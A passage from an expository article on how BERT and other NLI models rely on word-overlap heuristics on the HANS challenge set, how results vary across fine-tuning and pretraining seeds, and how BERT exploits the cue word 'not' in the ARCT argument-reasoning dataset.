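SPINN has the lowest MNLI score but the highest score on the subsequence pairs where the heuristic fails. In those pairs the hypothesis is not a unit of the premise's parse tree, so a model that builds meaning unit by unit never forms it as a phrase. The advantage is small, though, at 6% against BERT's 4%. SPINN also scored 11% on the non-entailed constituent pairs, but it scored slightly lower on the entailed ones, so part of that 11% may come from answering "non-entailment" more often.

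BERT did best on lexical overlap, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that a greater tendency to use word order may explain some of its success on MNLI. But it averaged only 12% accuracy over all the pairs where the heuristics fail. These figures come from a single fine-tuned model. When McCoy and colleagues later repeated the fine-tuning many times, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%.

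### Where BERT made exceptions

BERT's 12% was spread very unevenly across the templates. It got every subject-object swap wrong, for example accepting "The artist mentioned the senators" as a consequence of "The senators mentioned the artist". It did much better on some other types. Several constructions in HANS occur with both labels, so it is possible to check whether BERT distinguished valid inferences from invalid ones.

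| Construction | The hypothesis follows | BERT | The hypothesis does not follow | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | 100% | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. → The secretaries saw the actors. | 77% | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
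| Clause after an opening conjunction | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | 100% | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 49% |
| The main clause of such a sentence | Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced. → The judges danced. | 100% | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0% |
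| Clause under a verb | The president remembered that the actors performed. → The actors performed. | 99% | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Adverb | Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. → The lawyers advised the manager. | 100% | Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

BERT answered "entailment" for every passive pair, so its perfect score on the valid ones is no evidence that it identified who supported whom. On conjunctions, it correctly answered "non-entailment" for 39% of the invalid pairs, but it also gave that answer for 23% of the valid ones. The construction itself seems to have made BERT less likely to answer "entailment", so the 39% overstates what it could do.

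BERT accepted practically every clause after words like "because" but rejected 49% of those after conditional words like "if" and "unless", so it must have used the conjunction. It did not use it consistently, however. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't assert that either event happened, yet BERT never rejected "the lawyer danced". It may have learned a narrow exception for the clause directly after a conditional word without learning what a conditional sentence asserts.

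A correct answer on HANS may therefore depend on syntax no more than a wrong one does. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared the scores of many fine-tuned models and found that those avoiding the constituent heuristic tended to do worse on MNLI and on most of the other tests. The paper conjectures that these models fail to acquire syntax. Models that avoided the lexical overlap heuristic, however, tended to have higher MNLI accuracy. For all three heuristics, models that did better on the non-entailed pairs tended to do worse on the entailed ones.

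BERT also did worse on the subsequence pairs than on the constituent pairs, although the constituent heuristic is narrower. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their subsequence sentences may be harder, or that BERT may have learned a broad heuristic with exceptions for some complete clauses. The scores after "if" and "unless" fit the second explanation, but the subsequence set does contain some very difficult sentences.

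### Are the sentences too hard?

To measure how well people do on HANS, McCoy and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They divided the dataset into 114 categories, took 20 examples from each, and collected five judgments per example. Each worker labelled 57 examples and ten controls. In five of the controls the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis negated the premise. McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 workers who missed any control. The remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%.

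McCoy and colleagues compare the 76% with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman measured on MNLI, and conclude that HANS is harder for people. It probably is, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 92% is the accuracy of a five-person majority vote and the 76% is an average over individuals. If five people were each right 76% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. A vote on HANS would score somewhat lower, because some constructions confuse most readers and so the mistakes would not be independent. Much of the apparent gap may still come from the difference in scoring.

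People's errors also followed a different pattern from BERT's. The workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, whereas BERT was right on 97% and 12%. If the workers had been using the heuristics, they would have done much better on the entailed pairs. The comparison describes fairly careful readers, though. The 105 rejected workers spent 4.2 seconds per example, against 8.9 for the others, and hurried readers might rely more on overlap.

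Three of the subsequence templates produce garden-path sentences, which are famous for misleading people because their opening words suggest a wrong analysis. In "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", a reader first takes the professors to be the people presented. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested English speakers on similar sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Participants were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but averaged 37.0% on questions such as whether the man hunted the deer.

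That test was stricter than an ordinary reading task. The words appeared one at a time for 400 milliseconds each, so participants could not reread the sentence. Amouyal and colleagues also counted "yes" as wrong, although a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting it. The 37.0% includes reordered sentences such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which have no misleading opening. Part of the difficulty came from the plausibility of hunting a deer, since participants did better when a child ran into the woods instead.

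Plausibility affects how people read simpler sentences too. *Good enough processing*, a review of research on shallow reading, describes people who took "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man. Plausibility is less likely to mislead readers of HANS sentences, because their nouns are plausible in either role.

The garden-path templates account for little of BERT's failure. They are three of the 15 templates for non-entailed pairs, where the heuristics give the wrong answer, and BERT scored 2%, 0% and 10% on them. Leaving them out raises its average on all non-entailed pairs from 12% to 14%. BERT also labeled "The senators mentioned the artist" as entailing "The artist mentioned the senators", an error that difficulty for human readers cannot explain.

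### Are the sentences too artificial?

A model might fail on HANS because sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" are so unlike its training data. One way to check is to test it on sentences that people wrote and that have complete word overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, sorting the pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

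| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT on entailed pairs | BERT on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0% and under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

With complete overlap, BERT did about as badly on sentences written by crowdworkers as on sentences from templates. One crowdworker pair has the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug". The exact figure of 13.3% is uncertain, because SNLI has very few non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, and Rajaee and colleagues warn that such unusual groups contain a good deal of noise. BERT's true accuracy is higher if some of the pairs are mislabeled, but a great many would have to be mislabeled to close a gap of 86 points.

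BERT's strong preference for "entailment" on HANS appeared only with fine-tuning, so the template sentences alone do not produce it. Rajaee and colleagues tested a BERT model on HANS without fine-tuning by turning each pair into a text with a blank for "yes", "maybe" or "no". The model got 57.5% of the entailed pairs and 53.1% of the others right.

The same table shows that the problem is narrow. BERT usually did well on both labels when the hypothesis had a word or two that were not in the premise. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found a similar pattern in MNLI. Their BERT model correctly classified 12.9% of HANS's non-entailed pairs, but 82.5% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. They attribute the difference to constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences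 with "probably", and advise caution about the size of the drop on HANS.

The SNLI results point to another explanation, though unfamiliar constructions may well contribute. Many of the MNLI pairs that Joshi and colleagues selected have incomplete overlap, and BERT does well on those. If "Two men in wheelchairs" becomes "Two women in wheelchairs", a model can reject the hypothesis because of a single new word, without analyzing the sentence. But when every word matches, often only the order and grouping of the words distinguish a valid inference from an invalid one, and BERT mostly failed to use them.

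When overlap was low, BERT favored non-entailment and missed almost half of the true entailments. These may be harder to recognize because they depend on synonyms and general knowledge, but the steady trend across the table suggests that BERT's answers depended on the amount of overlap at every level, not only in the extreme case that HANS tests.

### From behavior to mechanism

A model that used the heuristics would score near zero on half of HANS, but a model that did something else might get the same score. McCoy and colleagues therefore write only that the models behaved "in a way consistent with the use of the heuristics". To learn more about how BERT reaches its answers, researchers have examined which training examples the answers depend on and which parts of the network produce them.

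Influence functions estimate how much a prediction would change if a particular training example counted for more or less in training. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied them to predictions on HANS and found that the model relied on training examples with high overlap. Adding a negation to a HANS example made the effect of overlap much weaker, and negation began to matter. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) retrieved the most influential training examples for HANS pairs that models had wrongly labelled "entailment", then highlighted the words that mattered most in those examples. The methods had fair to good success at picking out the overlapping words.

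In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) took a fine-tuned BERT model and disabled many of its attention heads, the components that determine which other words each word's vector draws on. They repeated this with different random seeds, each time looking for a smaller network that still gave the same answers on MNLI. With 70% of the components disabled, the remaining networks kept an MNLI accuracy of about 75% but misclassified almost all the HANS pairs on which the heuristics fail. Nine heads remained in all of these networks, and four of them mainly link words that occur in both sentences.

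A small part of BERT, in which several attention heads track repeated words, achieves most of the full model's accuracy on MNLI by itself and behaves as the heuristics predict. This is better evidence that BERT uses the heuristics than the HANS scores alone.

But BERT also needs these heads to do well on HANS. The full model that Bhaskar and colleagues studied got 86.7% of subject-object swaps right. It learned to do this late in fine-tuning, after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off. Disabling just one of the nine heads cut this score to 45.4%, and disabling three cut it to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The parts of the network that handle word order seem to build on the parts that detect repeated words.

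Joshi and colleagues explain this by noting that shared words are often necessary for entailment but not sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but it does not entail "The teacher paid the doctor". Even a perfect reader therefore has to keep track of shared words, but BERT mistakenly relies on them alone.

Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) offer a more skeptical reading of HANS in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their BERT models, fine-tuned on MNLI, averaged 97.7% on the entailed pairs and 32.4% on the non-entailed pairs. They then froze the models and trained a new linear classifier on the CLS token vectors to predict the HANS labels. It reached 95.6%, compared with 56.2% when they shuffled the labels. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that BERT does represent the difference between entailed and non-entailed pairs, but that the classifier fine-tuned on MNLI has its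 decision boundary in the wrong place.

The 95.6% shows that the vectors contain information distinguishing the two groups, but that information may not be about entailment. HANS has only 30 templates, each with a single label. A classifier trained on these pairs could learn that sentences beginning with "Probably" go with "non-entailment" and those beginning with "Certainly" go with "entailment", without representing what follows from either. Testing the classifier on templates it was not trained on would show whether it relies on such cues or on information about entailment.

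Delbari and Pilehvar also question whether overlap is the main cause of BERT's errors. They removed training examples from MNLI until the three labels were equally common at every level of overlap, then fine-tuned BERT on the remaining 235,000. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rose to 48.8%, but accuracy on the entailed pairs fell to 79.1%, so overall accuracy fell slightly, from 65.0% to 63.9%. They argue that overall accuracy should have improved if overlap were the main cause. But the changes by label are what one would expect if overlap had been pushing BERT toward "entailment". With the correlation gone, BERT gave that answer less often on both kinds of pair, but it had not learned to use word order to tell them apart.

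## One hundred fine-tuning runs with the same test score

The original HANS scores for BERT came from one fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning involves chance, because the new classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the random seed determines both. To find out how much they matter, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on MNLI 100 times, using the same pretrained weights and data each time and varying only these two factors.

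### Alike on MNLI, far apart on HANS

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set, and they made mostly the same mistakes. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, while two models with independent errors would agree on at most about 73%. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. Some of the 526 arguably have the wrong label in the dataset, and some require facts such as the length of a forearm. At least one has high word overlap. Its premise says that Ca'daan left Whitebelly behind and borrowed Gray Cloud, and its hypothesis swaps the two names.

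On HANS, the models differed much more:

| HANS group | Original run | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailment | 95% | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Subsequence, entailment | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Constituent, entailment | 98% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailment | 16% | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 4% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
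| Constituent, non-entailment | 16% | 3% | 13% | 24% |

McCoy and colleagues describe five of the six groups as reasonably consistent. The exception is the group of overlap pairs where the heuristic fails. In that group, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps and from 4% to 76% on sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", paired with "The doctors saw the manager". Passives were the only construction in the group on which every model failed, with a top score of 4%.

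Accuracy in the constituent group varied more across runs than the group's average suggests. It ranged from 14% to 70% on clauses that follow words like "if" and "unless", but never rose above 3% on two other constructions, which lowered the average.

### What one run can establish

The main HANS result held across the 100 runs. Even the best model got only 55% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, barely above chance, and all 100 did badly on the other two non-entailed groups. The original run was somewhat unlucky, though. Its 16% on overlap was one standard deviation below the mean, and it got none of the subject-object swaps right, while other runs of the same procedure got most of them right.

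Some comparisons between architectures also look weaker. SPINN's two-point lead over BERT on the non-entailed subsequence pairs is not evidence that parse trees help, because BERT's scores range from 1% to 14% across runs. BERT's lead on the overlap pairs is more reliable, since its worst run scored 5% and the other three models scored 1% or 2%. However, each of those three models had only one run.

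Small experiments on ways to improve HANS scores have the same problem. The standard deviation on the non-entailed overlap pairs is 12 points. If a researcher compares two training methods with five runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 12 × √(2/5), or about 7.6 points. A gap of up to 15 points could therefore be due to chance.

Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT models averaged 32.4% on all the non-entailed pairs. None of the 100 earlier models can have scored above 31%, the average of the highest scores in the three groups, so some difference in training other than the seed probably raised the later scores.

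### Is the variation real?

A model can score well on a test set by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 image classifiers with identical settings and split the test set in half. The top quarter of models on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

Jordan also fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, mostly from test-set noise. Jordan estimated that it would be 0.21 with an unlimited test set. For the larger model, whose fine-tuning is less stable, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between runs also appeared when the test data came from a different source than the training data. For one set of image classifiers, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs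 and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan describes the cause as unknown.

HANS is also out-of-distribution, so genuine differences are to be expected there. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT and several other models with ten seeds each and split the variance in accuracy into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

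Here N is the number of examples, and Cᵢ is 1 if a model gets example *i* right and 0 otherwise. The first part is the variance if each example changed between right and wrong independently. The second part measures how much examples change together. For BERT on MNLI, the total standard deviation was 0.24 points, and the first part alone would give 0.18. On HANS, the figures were 1.51 and 0.10. Squaring these standard deviations gives variances, so independent changes account for 56% of the variance on MNLI and less than half a percent on HANS.

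Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the templates. Sentences from one template are so similar that a model tends to get them all right or all wrong, which means a thousand of them may provide no more information than a few independent examples. The researchers call for more varied challenge sets.

But Jordan estimates the real differences between models by subtracting the first part from the total, which leaves almost exactly the second part. Jordan treats this quantity as evidence of a real difference, while Zhou and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the dataset. Both readings are reasonable. A model that starts to use word order should get hundreds of subject-object swaps right at once, and HANS is meant to detect this kind of change. The size of the change in score, however, depends on which constructions the templates cover, so a range of 5% to 55% does not measure how much the models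 differ on language in general.

Choosing a better checkpoint from each run did not remove the instability. Zhou and colleagues used most of HANS to select the best checkpoint from each BERT run, then tested it on the rest. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation barely fell, from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

### Many solutions with the same loss

McCoy and colleagues explain the variation in terms of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is high when the model gives the correct labels low probabilities. If each setting of all the weights is a position in a landscape, the loss is the height at that position. Training moves downhill until it reaches a low point, or minimum. If the landscape has many minima of about the same depth, the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches.

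MNLI probably allows many such minima, because so few of its training pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic that a model's loss is almost the same whether or not it handles subject-object swaps. The choice among them then depends on the learner's inductive bias, its preference for some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT's bias is too weak to determine the choice. They contrast BERT with people, who tend to learn similar grammars even though they hear different sentences as children. They suggest either building models with stronger biases or using training data that covers more constructions.

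This was a conjecture, since the experiment measured only the models' answers. Juneja and colleagues later used the same 100 models to examine the landscape itself in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*.

### Walking in a straight line between two models

If two models lie in separate valleys, the loss should rise somewhere on the way from one to the other. To check this, one takes the weights of two trained models, θ_A and θ_B, and mixes them:

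θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models. The mixture is a working network and needs no further training. Juneja and colleagues built mixtures at steps of 0.1 from α = 0 to α = 1 and measured the loss of each on 512 MNLI examples. If the loss does not rise above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two original models, the models are linearly mode connected. If it does, there is a barrier, whose height is the largest excess:

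barrier height = max over α of [L(θ_α) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B))]

For example, suppose the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.50 and the mixture halfway between them has a loss of 0.75. The straight line gives 0.45 at that point, so the excess is 0.30.

This measure can miss a hump that lies between two dips. If the losses along the path are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50, none is above the line between the endpoints, but the middle value is 0.15 above the dips on either side. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the "convexity gap", the largest barrier found on any stretch of the path.

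Earlier work on image classifiers had found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected. The BERT models were not all connected. The five best models on the non-entailed overlap pairs had no barriers between them, and neither did the five worst, but barriers separated the best from the worst. Grouping all 100 by their convexity gaps produced two clusters:

| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
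|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, non-entailed overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Juneja and colleagues used only MNLI examples to find the clusters, yet the clusters differ by 20 points on HANS. The convexity gaps measured on the training set were also informative. In principle, a researcher could spot models with different generalization strategies without a challenge set, though only a challenge set would show what the strategies were.

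They describe the larger cluster as using syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence like an unordered bag of words. Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on the non-entailed constituent pairs, as expected of models without syntax. Even the larger cluster's 30% accuracy is well below chance, and its members vary considerably, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Judging by the two clusters' means and standard deviations, cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in overlap accuracy.

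One objection is that the 12 models are just worse in general. The gap between the averages, in standard deviations of the larger cluster, is wider on MNLI (2.5) than on HANS (1.9). Juneja and colleagues reply that even the best of the 12 is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, but only 1.0 below on MNLI. Their better argument is the constituent pairs, because being worse in general would not make a model do better on them.

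The pattern is less clear on other tasks. Models fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions also formed two clusters, but the two clusters' F1 scores on a challenge set were close, at 0.436 and 0.424. Of 48 models trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, one stood apart from the rest, and it generalized best. RoBERTa models trained on MNLI formed no clear clusters and did better than BERT on the overlap pairs.

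Longer fine-tuning would probably not have merged the clusters. On the duplicate-question task, models near the edge of the weaker cluster sometimes moved toward the other one, but models near the center of the weaker cluster moved further into it.

The valleys are not completely separate, because Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the two kinds of model along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) found the same with image classifiers. They trained some models on pictures with an added box whose position gave away the correct class, and others on pictures without the box. Only the first kind relied on the box. Curved low-loss paths connected the two kinds, but straight ones did not. They argue that a barrier on the straight path means that two models respond to different features of the input,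 provided that reordering the neurons does not remove it. This supports the view that the BERT clusters use different rules, but a barrier does not identify those rules.

### Joining the bottom of one model to the top of another

Weight averaging treats the network as a whole, so it cannot show in which layers two models differ. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used model stitching to investigate this. They passed the output vectors of one model's first few layers to the remaining layers of another, and measured the combined network's accuracy on MNLI. If accuracy stays high, the second model can use the first model's vectors. Stitching often requires a small trained layer between the two parts, but these models started from the same pretrained weights, and Brown and colleagues connected them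 directly.

They used the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Joining any two at an early layer barely lowered accuracy. When the first model supplied more than three quarters of the layers, joining a good and a bad model lowered accuracy considerably, while joining two good or two bad models still barely lowered it. In a statistical comparison of the models' vectors on the same inputs, the difference also appeared in the later layers.

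Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build generally useful features in their early layers and rely on overlap or syntax only in layers near the end. The stitching results fit this conclusion, but the early layers would also be interchangeable if fine-tuning had barely changed them. The experiment also left out the 80 models between the two extremes.

### Changing the pretraining seed

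McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated as well. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds. Fine-tuned models agreed on 88.3% of the non-entailed HANS pairs when they shared a pretrained model and on 81.9% when they did not, which supports the conjecture.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a much larger effect in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models received only a code for each city, so they had to work out the geography from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In each training example, the cities were either all in the Americas or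 all elsewhere, while the out-of-distribution test examples combined cities from both groups.

The models had nearly the same loss after pretraining, and the median model scored 89% on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except for models with middling scores.

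They also tested what causes the differences. Training two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal vectors raised their accuracy on mixed examples to 27% and 28%, while training them to reproduce its outputs left accuracy at about 7%. Pythia-160M, a language model trained on ordinary text, reached 40.3% accuracy on a reasoning task after copying the vectors of a better version, compared with 25.6% for a control. This worked only with the deeper layers.

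In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, accuracy on swaps ranged from 0% to 66% when only the fine-tuning seed changed. BERT may resemble the middling models in that its pretrained vectors make a rule based on word order possible, but not easy, to learn. RoBERTa's better scores and lack of clear clusters after longer pretraining would fit this explanation, but the two experiments are too different to settle the question.

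### Seeds and larger models

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues fine-tuned models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on small samples of MNLI, often just 16 examples, and tested them on the overlap part of HANS. Larger models generally did better, but scores still varied widely over ten runs. Each run used different training examples, so the results don't separate the effect of the sample from that of other random choices. The researchers also found that 50 HANS examples were enough to follow a 13-billion-parameter model's progress. Scores on those examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set, as one would expect if results on similar sentences rise and fall together.

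Ordinary test scores can also depend on the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested five seeds on standard language tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 4.3 points on RTE, an inference task, and 0.3 points on detecting duplicate questions (variances of 18.22 and 0.07). The paper suggests that larger datasets may explain the more stable results. It also found no seed that was best across tasks, despite the popular belief that 42 is a good choice.

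*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, an August 2026 study of reasoning in Greek, had a similar problem with a 35-billion-parameter model. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points over three seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. This variation invalidated five conclusions that its authors had already written down. The model reasoned in Greek in every run, and its reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. But the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, which may explain part of the variation in accuracy.

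*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that researchers seldom compare many seeds on large models because fine-tuning them is expensive. That study also used three seeds. Three runs can reveal that results are unstable, but they can miss an uncommon outcome. If 12% of runs end up in a separate cluster, as with BERT on MNLI, three runs have a 68% chance of missing it, and ten runs have a 28% chance.

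## Argument reasoning and the word "not"

BERT's best-known result on argument reasoning also depends on the random seed. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned the larger BERT model 20 times on a test where people average about 80%, and the best run reached 77%. They found that single words in the answer options, above all "not", help predict which option is correct. On a version of the test where every word is equally common in right and wrong options, BERT scored no better than chance.

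### Claims, reasons and warrants

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) based its test, ARCT, on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments. People arguing for a claim give a reason but usually leave out the warrant, the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that it is bad to get wet.

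Each ARCT example has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and the model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. One example, slightly reworded, is about Google.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to use Google |
| Warrant | Other search engines do not redirect to Google |
| Alternative warrant | Every other search engine redirects to Google |

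With the alternative warrant, the same reason supports the opposite claim. If all other search engines lead back to Google, people have no real choice, and Google is a harmful monopoly. To work this out, a reader needs to know that Google is a search engine and that consumer choice affects whether a company is a monopoly.

Habernal and colleagues took their arguments from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Crowdworkers first wrote the alternative warrant, then changed it as little as possible to make it support the original claim. In one example, "Russia has the same objectives of the US" became "Russia has the opposite objectives of the US". Adding or removing "not" is often the smallest change that reverses a sentence. If workers tended to write the alternative warrant without a negation, this would explain why "not" is more common in correct warrants.

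The dataset has 1,970 examples: 1,210 for training from debates from 2011 to 2015, 316 for validation from 2016, and 444 for testing from 2017. To measure human accuracy, Habernal and colleagues gave 173 people ten questions each, drawn from a sample of 100 test examples. They averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. Niven and Kao label the 79.8% "untrained", but that average includes the trained participants.

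### The best of 20 runs

Five of BERT's 20 runs failed to train and ended close to 50%, a known problem when BERT has few training examples. The median over all 20 was 71.2%. The 15 successful runs averaged 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If scores are normally distributed with that spread, the best of 15 is typically about seven points above the average, so a top score of 77% is unsurprising and is a poor measure of BERT's usual performance. Niven and Kao repeated the experiment after fixing a bug in how they handled seeds, and got a median of 69.0% and a best run of 77.5%.

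A typical successful BERT run therefore scored about the same as GIST, the winner of a 2018 competition on ARCT, which averaged 71.1% using inference data such as SNLI. No other system in that competition exceeded 60%. Niven and Kao still found BERT's scores suspicious, because the task does not supply the knowledge about search engines or monopolies that its arguments require.

### How much "not" gives away

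Niven and Kao defined three quantities to measure how useful a word is as a cue. Let T₀⁽ⁱ⁾ and T₁⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sets of words in warrants 0 and 1 of example *i*, let yᵢ be the number of the correct warrant, and let *n* be the number of examples. The function 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Applicability: α_k = Σᵢ 1[k is in exactly one of T₀⁽ⁱ⁾ and T₁⁽ⁱ⁾]

Productivity: π_k = (1/α_k) Σᵢ 1[k is in T_yᵢ⁽ⁱ⁾ but not in the other set]

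Coverage: ξ_k = α_k / n

Applicability is the number of examples where word *k* appears in one warrant but not the other. Coverage is the share of the dataset that these examples make up. Productivity is the share of these examples where the warrant containing the word is correct. Because there are two warrants to choose from, a productivity of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model picks the warrant with "not" whenever only one has it and guesses otherwise. Its expected accuracy is

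accuracy = ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2

The last column of the table applies this formula to Niven and Kao's figures for "not".

| Examples | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy of the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| Whole dataset | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

"Not" is a useful cue in the training set but barely helps in the test set, where a rule based on it would get about 229 of the 444 examples right. BERT's best run got 342 right. If cues explain that score, BERT must have combined many of them. Niven and Kao found others, including "is", "do" and "are" and pairs such as "will not", but the other single words were less productive overall than "not".

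Niven and Kao also trained two simpler models, one that ignores word order and one that processes words in sequence, which averaged only 56.4% and 55.2% accuracy. Among the examples that were easy for each model, BERT relied on "not" less often than the simpler models did. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler patterns.

### Do cues explain the whole score?

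Niven and Kao also trained BERT on incomplete arguments, an experiment much like the hypothesis-only baselines for inference data.

| What BERT received | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

They conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance. In their argument, the best run with warrants alone scores 71.2%. Adding the reason raises the best score by 3.8 points and adding the claim raises it by 2.0, and these gains bring the sum to 77.0%.

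The two gains sum to exactly 5.8 points, or about 26 test examples, but seeing the reason could have helped BERT on the same examples as seeing the claim. The two together would then explain less than 5.8 points. A model with all the parts could also have gained some of those points by using the argument as a whole.

The same calculation fails with medians. Adding the reason lowers the median by 10.1 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2, so the predicted median for the full argument is 40.2%, but the actual median is 71.2%. The low medians probably reflect failed training, since a median of 50.3% means that about half the runs with claims and warrants did no better than chance. They are therefore a poor measure of how much information the claim or reason contains. But because the calculation works only for the best runs, it is weak evidence that cues explain all of BERT's performance.

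Comparing BERT's scores with and without the claim gives more convincing evidence. Without the claim, it is impossible to tell which warrant is correct, because each one supports a different side. Yet BERT's best run without the claim scored 75.0%, nine test examples short of its best run with the full argument. A model can therefore score in the mid-seventies without understanding the argument, although BERT may work differently when it has the claim.

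A model could also use general knowledge as a cue, rather than word statistics. Other search engines do not redirect to Google, so a model with that information could pick the true warrant without considering the argument. If correct warrants are true more often than alternative ones, this shortcut would raise the warrants-only score, just as "not" does.

### Negating the claim

Because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, Niven and Kao could create a second example from each original by negating the claim and swapping the correct answer. In the mirrored version of the Google example, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly. The reason and both warrants stay the same, but the correct warrant is now that every other search engine redirects to Google.

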